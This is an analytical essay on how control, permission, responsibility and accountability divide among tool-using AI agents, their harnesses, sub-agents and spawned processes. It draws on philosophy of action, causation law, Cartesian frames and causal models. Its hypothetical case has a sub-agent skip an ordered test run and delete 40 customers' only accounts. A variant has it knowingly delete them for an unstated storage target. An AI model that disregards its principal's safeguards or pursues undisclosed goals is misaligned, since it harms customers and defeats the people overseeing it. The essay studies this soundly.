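# Assigning control and responsibility to the sub-actions of tool-using AI agents

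## How an AI agent acts through tools and other processes

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out tasks. For example, an agent with access to a database can remove duplicate records itself, whereas a chatbot would explain how to remove them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) puts more weight on how an agent works over time, keeping its state from one turn to the next and pursuing a goal through a sequence of actions.

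An AI agent causes many of its effects indirectly. It may run a program that changes a file, which another program reads an hour later, or it may hand part of the work to a second agent that has its own tools. If the result is bad, assigning control and responsibility means working out which of these effects the first agent controlled, whether each step stayed within what it was free to do, and which person or company must answer for the damage. The answers depend on how the tools and processes work.

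### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or query a database by itself. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and harness work together in Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the computer's working environment and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a named operation with given inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and sends the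 longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model responds by calling a tool named "shell", which runs commands on the user's machine. The call's inputs are the folder to work in and a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, labelled with the same identifier as the call. The model now has the file's contents and can edit the file with a later call. Each tool call is one step, or sub-action, of the agent's work, and so is an instruction to another agent. According to Bolin, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

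At each step, the model can draw only on its training and the current prompt. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it, and when the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. An event on a company server that no tool call has touched does not appear in the prompt. What an agent knew when it took a step therefore depends mostly on what its prompt contained at that moment. An engineer can often look up that prompt, but there is no equivalent record of what a human employee knew.

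The loop also splits each step between model and harness. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* assigns reasoning to the model and nearly everything else to the harness, including running commands, collecting outputs, managing permissions and ending the loop. Bolin's account is more exact on the last point, since a turn ends when the model stops requesting tools. The model selects an operation, and the harness can run it, refuse it or ask the user first. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness alone, while the definitions from Anthropic and Chu cover the model and the harness as one system. The broader sense is more useful for determining who did what, because neither can delete a record without the other.

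### Programs, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

Some tools do one small thing, such as fetching a weather forecast, but the shell tool is much broader. A comment in Bolin's sample code describes it as a tool "for spawning new processes locally". A process is a running program. Most programs started this way finish within seconds and return their output to the harness. But a command can also start a program in the background that keeps running after the command has returned, or schedule the operating system to run a program every night. A spawned process is any program, scheduled job or agent that an agent starts and that can go on running without that agent.

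Processes that an agent spawns can outlast the loop that runs from the user's request to the agent's reply. When Codex writes its final message, the turn ends and control returns to the user. If the agent scheduled a job for midnight, that job will still run, but no model will be in the loop to read the result.

The limits on one tool do not necessarily apply to another. Codex runs its shell commands inside a sandbox, which restricts which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions. When a model calls both kinds of tool, one step of a task may run inside the sandbox and the next outside it.

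An agent can also start another agent, or give instructions to one that is already running. This second agent, called a sub-agent, has its own prompt and loop. Unlike a script, which is a short program that executes the lines its author wrote, a sub-agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and chooses its own steps. It may interpret the instruction in a way the first agent did not intend, or leave part of it out.

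In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that handing work over in this way means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. They set aside very simple cases in which a system calls one of its own routines, and focus on tasks with enough room for judgement that the receiver may have to divide the work again and perhaps pass some of it on.

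A task passed along in this way forms a delegation chain, which runs from the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, to whatever finally executes the work. Humans can be at any point in the chain, since an AI agent can also delegate to a person. Tomašev and colleagues see a particular danger in long chains. They borrow from organisation theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that this zone is wide in present AI systems because a model complies with any request that does not trip a safety rule. If every agent in a chain behaves like that, a small misunderstanding near the top passes unquestioned to the bottom. They infer this from how the systems work and do not measure how often it happens.

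### The duplicate accounts

In a hypothetical case with ordinary details, a manager asks an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts from the company's database.

1. The agent queries the database for accounts that appear to belong to the same customer.
2. It writes a script to delete the surplus accounts.
3. It asks the manager to approve the script, and the manager does so with one click.
4. It starts a sub-agent and instructs it to do a test run, in which the script lists the accounts without deleting them, and then to run the script for real.
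5. The sub-agent skips the test run and goes straight to the real one.
6. The script deletes 1,200 accounts. Of these, 1,160 are duplicates. The other 40 are the only accounts that 40 customers had.
7. That night a scheduled company job compares the customer list with the previous day's copy and emails everyone who has dropped off it. Forty people learn that their accounts are closed.

Neither agent had any information about the nightly job, and neither had permission to send email.

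In this delegation chain, the manager delegates to the agent, the agent to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent to the script. The nightly job is outside the chain. The company set it up for its own reasons, and nobody in the chain started it or gave it an instruction, but it read a list that the script had altered. An agent can thus act through a process either by starting it or by changing the data that an existing process depends on, and only the first appears among the agent's tool calls. The complete record of both agents' steps would include the launch of the script but no mention of email.

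That gap makes counts of risky actions less reassuring. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database and sending an external email among the tasks that cannot be undone, and they want stricter safeguards for such tasks. Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude assessed each call in isolation, because Anthropic could not reconstruct how the calls fitted together. In the duplicate-accounts case, the company could probably restore the 40 accounts from a backup, but it could not unsend the emails. Anthropic's method would not have counted those emails, because no agent made a tool call to send them.

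No single step in the story looks alarming either. Chu observes that attacks on agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that were each authorised. Here, a query, a script, an approval and a routine notification are enough to produce the duplicate accounts without an attacker.

### Four questions about one outcome

When the complaints arrive, people at the company will ask whose fault it was. That question combines at least four others, which can have different answers.

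A party controls an outcome if it can both ensure it and prevent it, whatever the rest of the world does. This definition has an exact formal version. The sub-agent nearly had such control over the deletion, because it could run the script or leave it alone, and either choice made the result almost certain. The manager could stop the deletion by withholding approval, but could not ensure that it would go correctly. Neither agent controlled the emails in this sense. They could have prevented the emails by leaving the 40 accounts in place, but they could not have ensured them, because the emails also depended on the nightly job. If an administrator had switched that job off for maintenance, the same deletion would have produced no emails.

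A permission lets a given party perform a given operation on a given resource. The sub-agent had permission to run the script on the customer database. Skipping the test run violated its instructions but not its permissions, because permission to delete records did not depend on whether the script had been tested. The nightly job had permission to send email. Every operation was therefore permitted, yet 40 customers received emails because of work by two agents that had no permission to send any. Whoever withheld that permission presumably wanted to keep the agents from contacting customers, but withholding it did not achieve this.

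Responsibility is the extent to which one can rightly trace an outcome to a party, given what that party caused, knew and could have avoided. The first agent handled the query and the script, one of which introduced the mistake about the 40 accounts. The sub-agent did not make the mistake, but it removed a chance to catch it. It is hard to say how good that chance was, because some person or agent would have had to notice 40 wrong entries in the test run's list of 1,200 accounts. The manager's share depends on what the approval request displayed and whether a careful reader could have found the fault in it. The agents are less responsible for the emails than for the deletions, because neither had any information about the job that sent them. Whoever built that job without a check on sudden mass closures has a larger share of the responsibility for the emails. Some philosophers would object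 that software cannot be morally responsible for anything. Even on that view, one still has to decide how much of the outcome to trace to each step, if only to know what to repair.

Accountability, finally, is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and only a person or an organisation can have it. The 40 customers will turn to the company, and they have no reason to care which of two agents left out a test. Inside the company, the manager may have to explain what happened, despite having controlled very little of it after the click. The sub-agent had the most direct control over the deletion but has no accountability, because it cannot apologise to a customer, pay compensation or lose its job.

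Each of these questions has to be answered separately. Even if the sub-agent had permission to run the script, running it untested may have been unreasonable. And even if the company must compensate its customers, its engineers still have to determine which step to change.

### How much agents now do unattended

A patient engineer could work through a case with two agents and one script by hand, and many uses of agents are still on that scale or smaller. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced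 users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching it, but they no longer review each step before it happens.

The number of agents working together has also grown. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before it goes ahead, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or some 21,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. These figures come from Anthropic itself, which has unusual resources for monitoring. A company that asks an agent to tidy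 its customer list may have no check other than a manager who approves the agent's actions.

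## What an agent does itself and what it brings about through others

People do most things by doing something else. Someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving a finger. In the duplicate-accounts case, the sub-agent deleted 1,200 accounts by running a script, and ran the script by producing a tool call. Philosophers of action have long argued about where such a series starts and how much of what follows counts as the actor's own doing.

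### Basic actions

Arthur Danto used the term "basic action" for something a person does without doing anything else in order to do it. In an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, a man works the lever of a pump, which sends poisoned water to a house. He poisons the household by pumping the water, and he pumps the water by moving his hands, so neither action is basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives Danto's reason for thinking that basic actions must exist. If doing anything required first doing something else, nobody could ever begin to act.

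Donald Davidson agreed that action starts with movements of the body, but he denied that bringing about their effects is an additional action. He wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In his example, a queen kills the king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the poison kills him. "Moving her hand" and "killing the king" describe the same event.

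Danto and Joel Feinberg held instead that a simple act, such as moving an arm, causes a separate and more complex act, such as opening a door. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, takes Davidson's side. The arm's movement causes the door to open. If it also caused a separate act of opening the door, which in turn caused the door to open, the movement would cause the same event both directly and indirectly. Fink finds this implausible and prefers to say that there is a single act, which people can describe with or without its effects.

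Alvin Goldman counted more finely, holding that the pumper performed three acts, each by way of the one before. He also saw that one act can give rise to another without causing it. A driver who holds out an arm signals a turn because a convention makes that gesture a signal. Likewise, the manager's click was an approval because the company treats a click on that button as consent.

The difference between the two ways of counting shows when an effect is delayed. The sub-agent ran the script before the nightly job sent the emails. If running the script and bringing about the emails were one event, the sub-agent would have finished bringing about the emails before any email existed. Davidson's defenders reply that this sounds odd but is true, just as it is true that a man married his widow. An investigator at the company doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either count the sub-agent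 did nothing more after it started the script, and there is no later action by the sub-agent to look for.

### The accordion effect

Feinberg noticed that a description of an action can expand to include its results, which he called the accordion effect. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Davidson made the broader claim that agents cause whatever their actions cause.

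Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, explains that Feinberg's version is narrower because it needs a verb whose meaning includes the result, as "kill" includes a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident by running a stop light. Such a verb may also not apply when the effect runs through another person, because causing someone to move a finger is different from moving that person's finger.

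It is therefore fair to say that the sub-agent deleted 40 customers' only accounts, but false to say that it emailed 40 customers, although its action was among the causes of the emails. Anyone writing an incident report has to choose between "sent" and "caused" carefully, because the two verbs lead readers to look for different faults.

The choice of description also affects what counts as intentional. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar. His action is intentional when described as flipping the switch but not when described as alerting the burglar. If we credit the sub-agent with intentions, we could likewise say that it ran the script intentionally but deleted the 40 accounts unintentionally. Lawyers also select which descriptions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a negligent driver, Smith.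 It may matter that he drove at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area, but not that he drove a Mercedes. In the sub-agent's case, "ran the script" describes what the first agent ordered but omits what went wrong, which was running it without a test.

William Alston, who was interested in whether people can choose their beliefs, drew a different distinction, between direct and indirect voluntary control. A person has direct control over an outcome if they can bring it about at once, in one uninterrupted act. Opening a door counts, even though it involves turning a handle. Control is indirect when the outcome takes a series of separate actions over a longer period, as repainting a house does. By this measure the sub-agent had direct control over the deletion, which took one command. The first agent's control was indirect, because the deletion depended on a query, a script, an approval and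 another agent's cooperation, and the project could have stopped at any of these steps.

### The basic action of a language-model agent

A language-model agent has no body to move, so its basic action could instead be producing text, issuing a tool call or completing an operation. For the sub-agent, these would be writing the command, sending it to the harness as a request, and deleting the accounts.

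Producing text looks like the closest match to moving a finger. A computer has to do a great deal of arithmetic before any text appears, but by Fink's reasoning about bodily movement, that arithmetic is part of producing the text and not something the model does beforehand. Fink was answering James Montmarquet, who objected to Davidson that brain events and muscle contractions have to come before an arm can rise. Fink replied that "moving my arm" can mean either the arm's motion or the person's act of causing that motion, and that the internal events belong to the act.

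Treating text as the basic action is a problem because text alone may do nothing. If the sub-agent had quoted the delete command in a message to the manager, no accounts would have been deleted. The command took effect because it was in the format that the harness treats as a request. A convention turns the text into a tool call, as in Goldman's example of the driver's arm.

That makes the tool call a better candidate. It is the smallest thing the model does that can start an operation, and the model can issue a call even if the operation then fails. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, imagines a paralysed patient who tries to move an arm and cannot. He suggests that the body is as much a part of nature as a weight too heavy to lift, so trying may be all that anyone ever does. A call that the harness refuses is similar, because the model has done everything it can and the operation does not start.

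The completed operation can also be defended as the agent's basic action. A passage posted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) treats hammering as a single activity that extends beyond the body, rejecting Davidson's picture in which a person moves a hand and thereby causes the hammer to move. An agent that edits a file, reads the result and corrects its next edit uses its tools in much this way. The deletion script was different because neither agent guided it between its first deletion and its last, and Harry Frankfurt held that a person acts only while guiding the movement. The completed operation is thus a plausible basic action when results keep coming back to the model but a poor one for a process that runs unattended, while the tool call works in both cases.

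### The argument that an agent controls only its outputs

If an agent's basic action ends at the tool call, the agent may seem to do nothing directly to the world. The argument has five lines.

1. An agent directly controls an effect only if nothing outside the agent has to act for the effect to occur.
2. The agent is the language model.
3. The model's only output is text.
4. Text changes a file, a database or a mailbox only if software outside the model acts on it.
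5. Therefore the agent directly controls its text, and all its effects on the world are indirect.

Lines 3 and 4 follow from how the agent loop works. Line 2 is easier to dispute, because Anthropic and Chu both count the model and the harness as one system. But the same problem arises if the agent includes the harness, because its outputs are then commands to the operating system, and the database software still has to carry them out.

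Even if this account is correct, a critic can object that it makes the distinction between direct and indirect effects useless. It classes both printing a README file and deleting 40 customers' accounts as indirect, and a label that applies to every effect cannot help anyone divide responsibility between steps. The account would also excuse too much, since Davidson's queen only moved her hand and nobody would acquit her for that reason.

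The best reply is to reject the idea in line 1 that an effect is direct or indirect in itself. Relative to a named intermediary, an effect is indirect if it passes through that intermediary and direct if it does not. The table shows how this applies to three effects of the first agent's model.

| Effect | Relative to the harness | Relative to the sub-agent | Relative to the nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
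| The list of suspected duplicates | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| The deletion of 1,200 accounts | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| The 40 emails | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

If the harness counts as the intermediary, every effect is indirect, which is the critic's complaint. If the sub-agent does, the table separates what the first agent's model did through its own harness from what depended on another agent's choices. If the nightly job does, the table singles out the emails, the only effect that needed a process nobody in the delegation chain had started.

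MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of cause and effect, similarly treat agency itself as relative to the variables in a model. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to turn on his sprinkler, which affects how green his grass is. If the sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass. He could still walk around his garden, but representing that would require a model with other variables.

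Relative directness lets people pick whichever intermediary suits them. A developer who wants to play down an agent's part can always name the harness. The choice of intermediary should instead depend on the question being asked. The relevant intermediary is the nightly job if the company wants to know why withholding permission to send email did not prevent the emails, but it is the sub-agent if the company wants to know why there was no test run. Directness also does not measure control, which depends on what an agent can ensure and prevent, because an indirect effect may be almost certain to follow.

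### When a later choice breaks the chain

Unlike a poison, a human intermediary can choose what to do next, and many people feel that responsibility passes to whoever made the later choice. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of it in *Causation in the Law*.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes their formula. Under it, a second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting in concert. The formula rests on the idea that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be somebody else's doing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on it in *Kennedy (no 2)* to hold that a defendant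 who supplied a drug had not caused its injection, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject himself.

Courts do not apply the formula consistently. In *Blaue*, the victim of an attack refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. The refusal was deliberate and informed, but it did not break the chain of causation between the attack and the death. Courts have also held that a hostage-taker caused the hostage's death when a police officer fired at him and killed the hostage.

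*Novus Actus and Beyond* builds on a different principle, proposed by Feinberg. The more a person's reaction is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation, whether or not it is voluntary. Feinberg also compared provoking someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight stimulus sets off an act, the explanation lies mostly in the person who acted, but if it took an extreme stimulus, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who lived in constant pain until doctors in Belgium ended his life at his request. On Feinberg's approach, his decision does not break the chain, because only her attack could have brought him to it. The jury, asked whether his death had been reasonably foreseeable, convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder.

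Hart and Honoré's account is better supported as a description of how people think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds that both of their main principles are well founded. People tend to pick out free choices and abnormal events when they select the cause of an outcome. That tendency may explain why people so readily blame a sub-agent that ignored an instruction, but it does not show that the sub-agent is to blame.

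### Scripts, sub-agents and people who are persuaded

A deterministic script does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. The deletion script removed every account on its list and would have done so whatever the list contained, so, like the queen's poison, it could not intervene. The nightly job had no choice to make either. An abnormal run might still have broken the causal chain, but the job ran that night as it did every night.

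A sub-agent is harder to classify than a script. MacDermott and colleagues regard adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to make the grass green, would probably water it less if he had a kind of grass that needed less water. Engineers could test the sub-agent for the same trait by giving it the task many times, telling it in half the trials that the database has no backup, so a mistake would be permanent, and counting how often it skips the test run. If it skipped the test run less often in those trials, its choice would depend on the consequences, unlike the script's behaviour.

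Even so, its choice would not meet Hart and Honoré's formula. Without the test run's list, the sub-agent had no information about the 40 wrong entries. The two agents were also acting in concert on the deletion, which the first agent had ordered. Skipping the test is different, because the first agent had asked for the opposite. On Feinberg's principle, if sub-agents regularly leave out part of an instruction, the omission was expectable and the causal chain back to the first agent holds, but if they almost never do, the omission looks more like an intervention. A company could measure how often this happens with the models it uses.

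Now suppose that the sub-agent had no permission to run the script and persuaded a database administrator to run it. Hart and Honoré's conditions would fit the administrator much better, provided that the sub-agent told the truth and the administrator was not simply helping with the same task. A false report of a successful test would change this result, because the administrator's decision would not have been informed. According to *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another has caused that person's act, but they are slower to say it of someone who only advises or encourages.

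The manager's approval raises a similar problem. In *Field*, another case in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the Court of Appeal accepted a comparison with a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a friend has promised to help if he gets into trouble. The friend does not intend to help, so the swim is more dangerous than the swimmer believes. If the approval request mentioned a test run, the manager also agreed to something safer than what took place. The first agent did not lie, since it did order the test, but the manager's consent was still uninformed on the point that mattered. The approval therefore does not break the causal link between the first agent and the deletion.

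For a sub-agent's choice to count as an intervening act, all of the following would have to be true:

- Its instructions and permissions left it at least one other course of action.
- Its prompt contained the facts that made the act harmful.
- Different facts would have led it to act differently.
- The agent that instructed it had neither misled it nor put it under pressure.
- The act served some end outside the task that the two agents shared, and the instructing agent had no good reason to expect it.

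The sub-agent in the example meets the first condition, because it could have done the test run, but fails the second. Suppose instead that it had done the test run, found that 40 of the listed customers had no other account, and deleted those accounts anyway to meet a storage target that the first agent had never mentioned. Hart and Honoré's formula would then fit, if software can take the place of the person in it. Those who reject that substitution would say that no choice by software can break a causal chain. They would have to trace the deletion to a human who chose freely and knew the facts, and there may be no such human in the duplicate-accounts case.

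## When an agent controls an effect: ensuring, preventing and influencing

A sub-agent's choice limits what the instructing agent can bring about, whether or not that choice breaks a causal chain. In the duplicate-accounts case, the first agent could have kept the 40 accounts safe by testing and running the script itself. Handing the script to a sub-agent did not guarantee the wrongful deletion, because a careful sub-agent might have found the mistake. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave exact definitions of "preventing" and "ensuring", which fit this difference.

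### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a Cartesian frame as a set A of options for an agent, a set E of possible states of its environment, and a rule that takes an option a and a state e and returns the resulting world, a · e. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each state and the resulting world in each cell.

An outcome S is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which 40 customers lose their only accounts. Garrabrant defines three relations between an agent and an outcome:

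- The agent can ensure S if some option a gives a world in S for every state e. At least one row of the table then lies entirely inside S.
- The agent can prevent S if some option a gives a world outside S for every state e. At least one row then lies entirely outside S.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. It controls whether it carries the umbrella, but not the weather. It can prevent being out in the rain without an umbrella, but it cannot ensure that outcome, because the sun may shine. If the agent sees the weather first, it can also choose to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine, so it also controls whether its choice matches the weather.

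These definitions don't require us to identify an agent's basic action. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proposes looking at all the facts that an agent can force to be true or false, including facts downstream of its immediate outputs. It then matters less whether we treat a person's output as mouth movements or spoken words, or an AI agent's output as a tool call or the finished operation.

### The duplicate accounts as a matrix

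Suppose the first agent can test the script and run the corrected version, delegate the work to the sub-agent, or do nothing. The sub-agent is either careful or careless, and the nightly job is either on or off. To keep the table small, assume that a careful sub-agent always tests the script and finds the 40 wrong entries, while a careless one always skips the test. "Clean" means that only the duplicates are gone, and "loss" means that the 40 other accounts are gone too.

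| First agent's option | Careful, job on | Careful, job off | Careless, job on | Careless, job off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tested script | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Delegate | Clean | Clean | Loss and emails | Loss |
| Do nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first agent controls whether the duplicates disappear, because they are gone in every cell of the top two rows and remain in every cell of the bottom row. It does not control the wrongful deletion, because two of its options prevent that deletion but no row contains it in every cell. The same is true of the emails, which appear in only one cell.

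If we count the sub-agent as part of the agent, the pair chooses both whether to delegate and how carefully to do the work, leaving only the nightly job in the environment.

| The pair's option | Job on | Job off |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tested script, or delegate and be careful | Clean | Clean |
| Delegate and be careless | Loss and emails | Loss |
| Do nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The pair can ensure the wrongful deletion by choosing the middle row and prevent it by choosing either of the other rows, so it controls the deletion. The pair still does not control the emails, because no option produces them when the job is off.

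The sub-agent's own frame has two rows, careful and careless, and the first agent's choice is part of its environment. The sub-agent can prevent the wrongful deletion by being careful, but it cannot ensure the deletion, because the first agent might not delegate. The two agents control the deletion only together. Once the first agent has delegated, the columns for its other choices drop out, and the sub-agent controls the deletion.

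The pair's control is odd, though, because both agents would have to settle on the careless route to use it, and in the example the first agent ordered a test. A team's frame contains everything its members could do together, whether or not they have any means of agreeing on it.

### Where the agent ends

The two tables describe the same events with the boundary in different places. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the boundary as a chosen way of dividing up the world. It also studies how an agent in one frame relates to an agent in another, and calls the smaller agent a "subagent". This formal term covers much more than an AI system working for another one.

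In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, an additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. If the first agent commits to never delegating, it loses the middle row of its table and becomes an additive subagent of the original. A multiplicative subagent is one member of a team. Its options are less refined than the team's, and its environment includes the other members' choices. The first agent is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, since it can choose to delegate, but only the pair can choose to delegate and be careful.

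Making a commitment matters to an engineer because it changes what can happen: a first agent that never delegates cannot cause the loss in the table. Moving the boundary changes only the description, since both agents keep every option they had. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any subagent relation can be split into one commitment and one boundary move. For example, if the sub-agent's tools blocked untested scripts, we could reach its frame from the pair's by removing the careless option and then moving the first agent into the environment.

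The theory has no rule for where the boundary should go, but a reasonable guide is who can settle the choices inside it. An engineer who configures both agents can treat them as one, because that engineer can change how either behaves. An engineer who writes only the first agent's instructions should leave the sub-agent in the environment, or the analysis will overstate the first agent's control.

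The list of options matters as much as the boundary. In an example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. She controls the dessert even with Bob in her environment, because she can always pick it herself. Likewise, if the first agent had a fourth option, running the untested script itself, that row would contain a loss in every cell, and the agent would control the wrongful deletion alone. An agent that can run a tested script with its shell tool can usually run an untested one, so leaving out that row needs a reason, such as a harness that blocks untested deletions. It isn't enough that the first agent would never choose the option, because control concerns what the agent could do.

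The level of description can also change the analysis. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to merge detailed worlds into coarser ones and then combine any rows that become identical. If the company's records showed only whether the duplicates were gone, "clean" and "loss" would become the same world, and running a tested script would look like the same act as delegating to a careless sub-agent.

### How strict the definition is

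One unlikely state of the environment can remove all control. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds to the umbrella example a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. No option avoids that world, so the agent no longer controls anything, not even whether it carries an umbrella. Similarly, if the second table had a column for the company's database being offline for the whole period, the pair could not ensure the deletion, although most people would still say that the pair controlled it.

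The remedy is to assume that certain states do not occur and delete their columns. Ruling out states never takes control away from an agent, and neither does adding options. But the analyst chooses these assumptions, so a claim about control is incomplete without them. If the company assumes that the database is online, the pair controls the deletion. If it also assumes that the nightly job is on, the pair controls the emails too.

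Such claims can be checked against Garrabrant's (2020) observation in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that the environment cannot prevent what the agent can ensure. The first agent can ensure that no wrongful deletion takes place, so the sub-agent and the nightly job cannot force one. This is reassuring only if the first agent knows which option is safe.

A frame does not specify what the agent knows, but Garrabrant does define what it can observe. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. If the first agent could observe in advance whether its sub-agent was careful, it could delegate only to a careful one. But it might have every safe option in the table without realising that the script was faulty. It could also prevent the loss by doing nothing, but then it would abandon the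 task. So if an agent could have prevented the loss, it had a safe option, but it did not necessarily have a reason to take it.

### Influence without control

Ensuring and preventing do not depend on probability, so an agent that delegates a dangerous job to a sub-agent that fails once in a million tries gets the same verdict as one whose sub-agent fails half the time. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over the environment to future work.

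Suppose the sub-agent is careless 10% of the time and the nightly job runs 90% of the time. The chance of a wrongful deletion is 0 if the first agent runs the tested script or does nothing, and 0.1 if it delegates. The emails are sent only if the sub-agent is careless and the job runs, so delegating raises their chance from 0 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The first agent therefore influences both outcomes but does not control either of them.

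The figure of 0.09 holds if the sub-agent is equally likely to be careless whether or not the nightly job is on. The chance of emails would be 0 if the sub-agent were careless only on nights when the job was off, and 0.1 if it were careless only on nights when the job was on.

An agent can strongly influence an effect without controlling it. After the delegation, a careless choice by the sub-agent raises the chance of the emails from 0 to 90%, but the sub-agent still cannot ensure them. Small influences also add up. If the first agent delegates 22 such jobs and the sub-agent's lapses are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion is about 90%, though the first agent still cannot ensure even one.

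### Counterfactuals in a causal model

Researchers calculate such differences with a structural causal model. The model has a variable for each relevant fact, and each variable has an equation that sets its value from its causes and random noise. In the example, the first agent's choice and the sub-agent's care determine whether the 40 accounts survive. The accounts and the nightly job then determine whether any emails go out.

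To find an action's effect, one replaces its equation with a fixed value, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates. The total causal effect is the probability of the outcome under that action minus its probability under a reference action. If the action is delegating and the reference action is running the tested script, the effect on the emails is 0.09 − 0 = 0.09.

After the emails have gone out, an investigator can use the record to infer the noise, here that the sub-agent was careless and the job was on. The investigator then changes the first agent's action and recalculates with the same noise. If the first agent had run the tested script, the chance of the emails would have been 0 instead of 1. The difference between the changed case and the actual one is called the total counterfactual effect. Delegating added only 0.09 to the chance of the emails beforehand, but in hindsight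 they depended on it completely. The 0.09 is the figure needed to decide whether to permit delegation, while the total counterfactual effect is needed to explain the 40 emails.

Neither figure separates the direct effect of the first agent's action from its effect through another agent's behaviour. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a medical example to address this problem. An AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician may override it. The patient dies, and the causal model indicates that a different suggestion would probably have prevented the death. This may be because the alternative treatment was better for the patient, or because it was no better but suggesting it would have led the clinician to step in with a third treatment.

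The method compares three worlds. In the actual world, everything happens as it did. In the changed world, the AI makes the other suggestion and everyone responds naturally. In the mixed world, the AI's actions stay as they were, but the clinician acts as in the changed world. The clinician-specific effect, the part that works through the clinician's behaviour, is the difference in outcome between the mixed world and the actual world.

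An older method, path-specific effects, switches off chosen links in the causal model and uses only two worlds. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that it can miss the clinician's part. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different suggestion might change the patient's condition and therefore when the clinician takes over. One natural version of the older method blocks that route, so it always gives an effect of zero.

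The same comparison distinguishes two ways the first agent could have saved the duplicate accounts. Suppose a stricter instruction would have made the sub-agent do the test run. In the mixed world, the sub-agent gets the original instruction but does the test anyway, so the accounts survive and the whole effect runs through the sub-agent's behaviour. Suppose instead that the first agent had corrected the script before handing it over, and the sub-agent would still have skipped the test. The mixed world then has the faulty script and no test, just like the actual world, so none of the effect runs through the sub-agent's behaviour.

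### How often effects run through another agent

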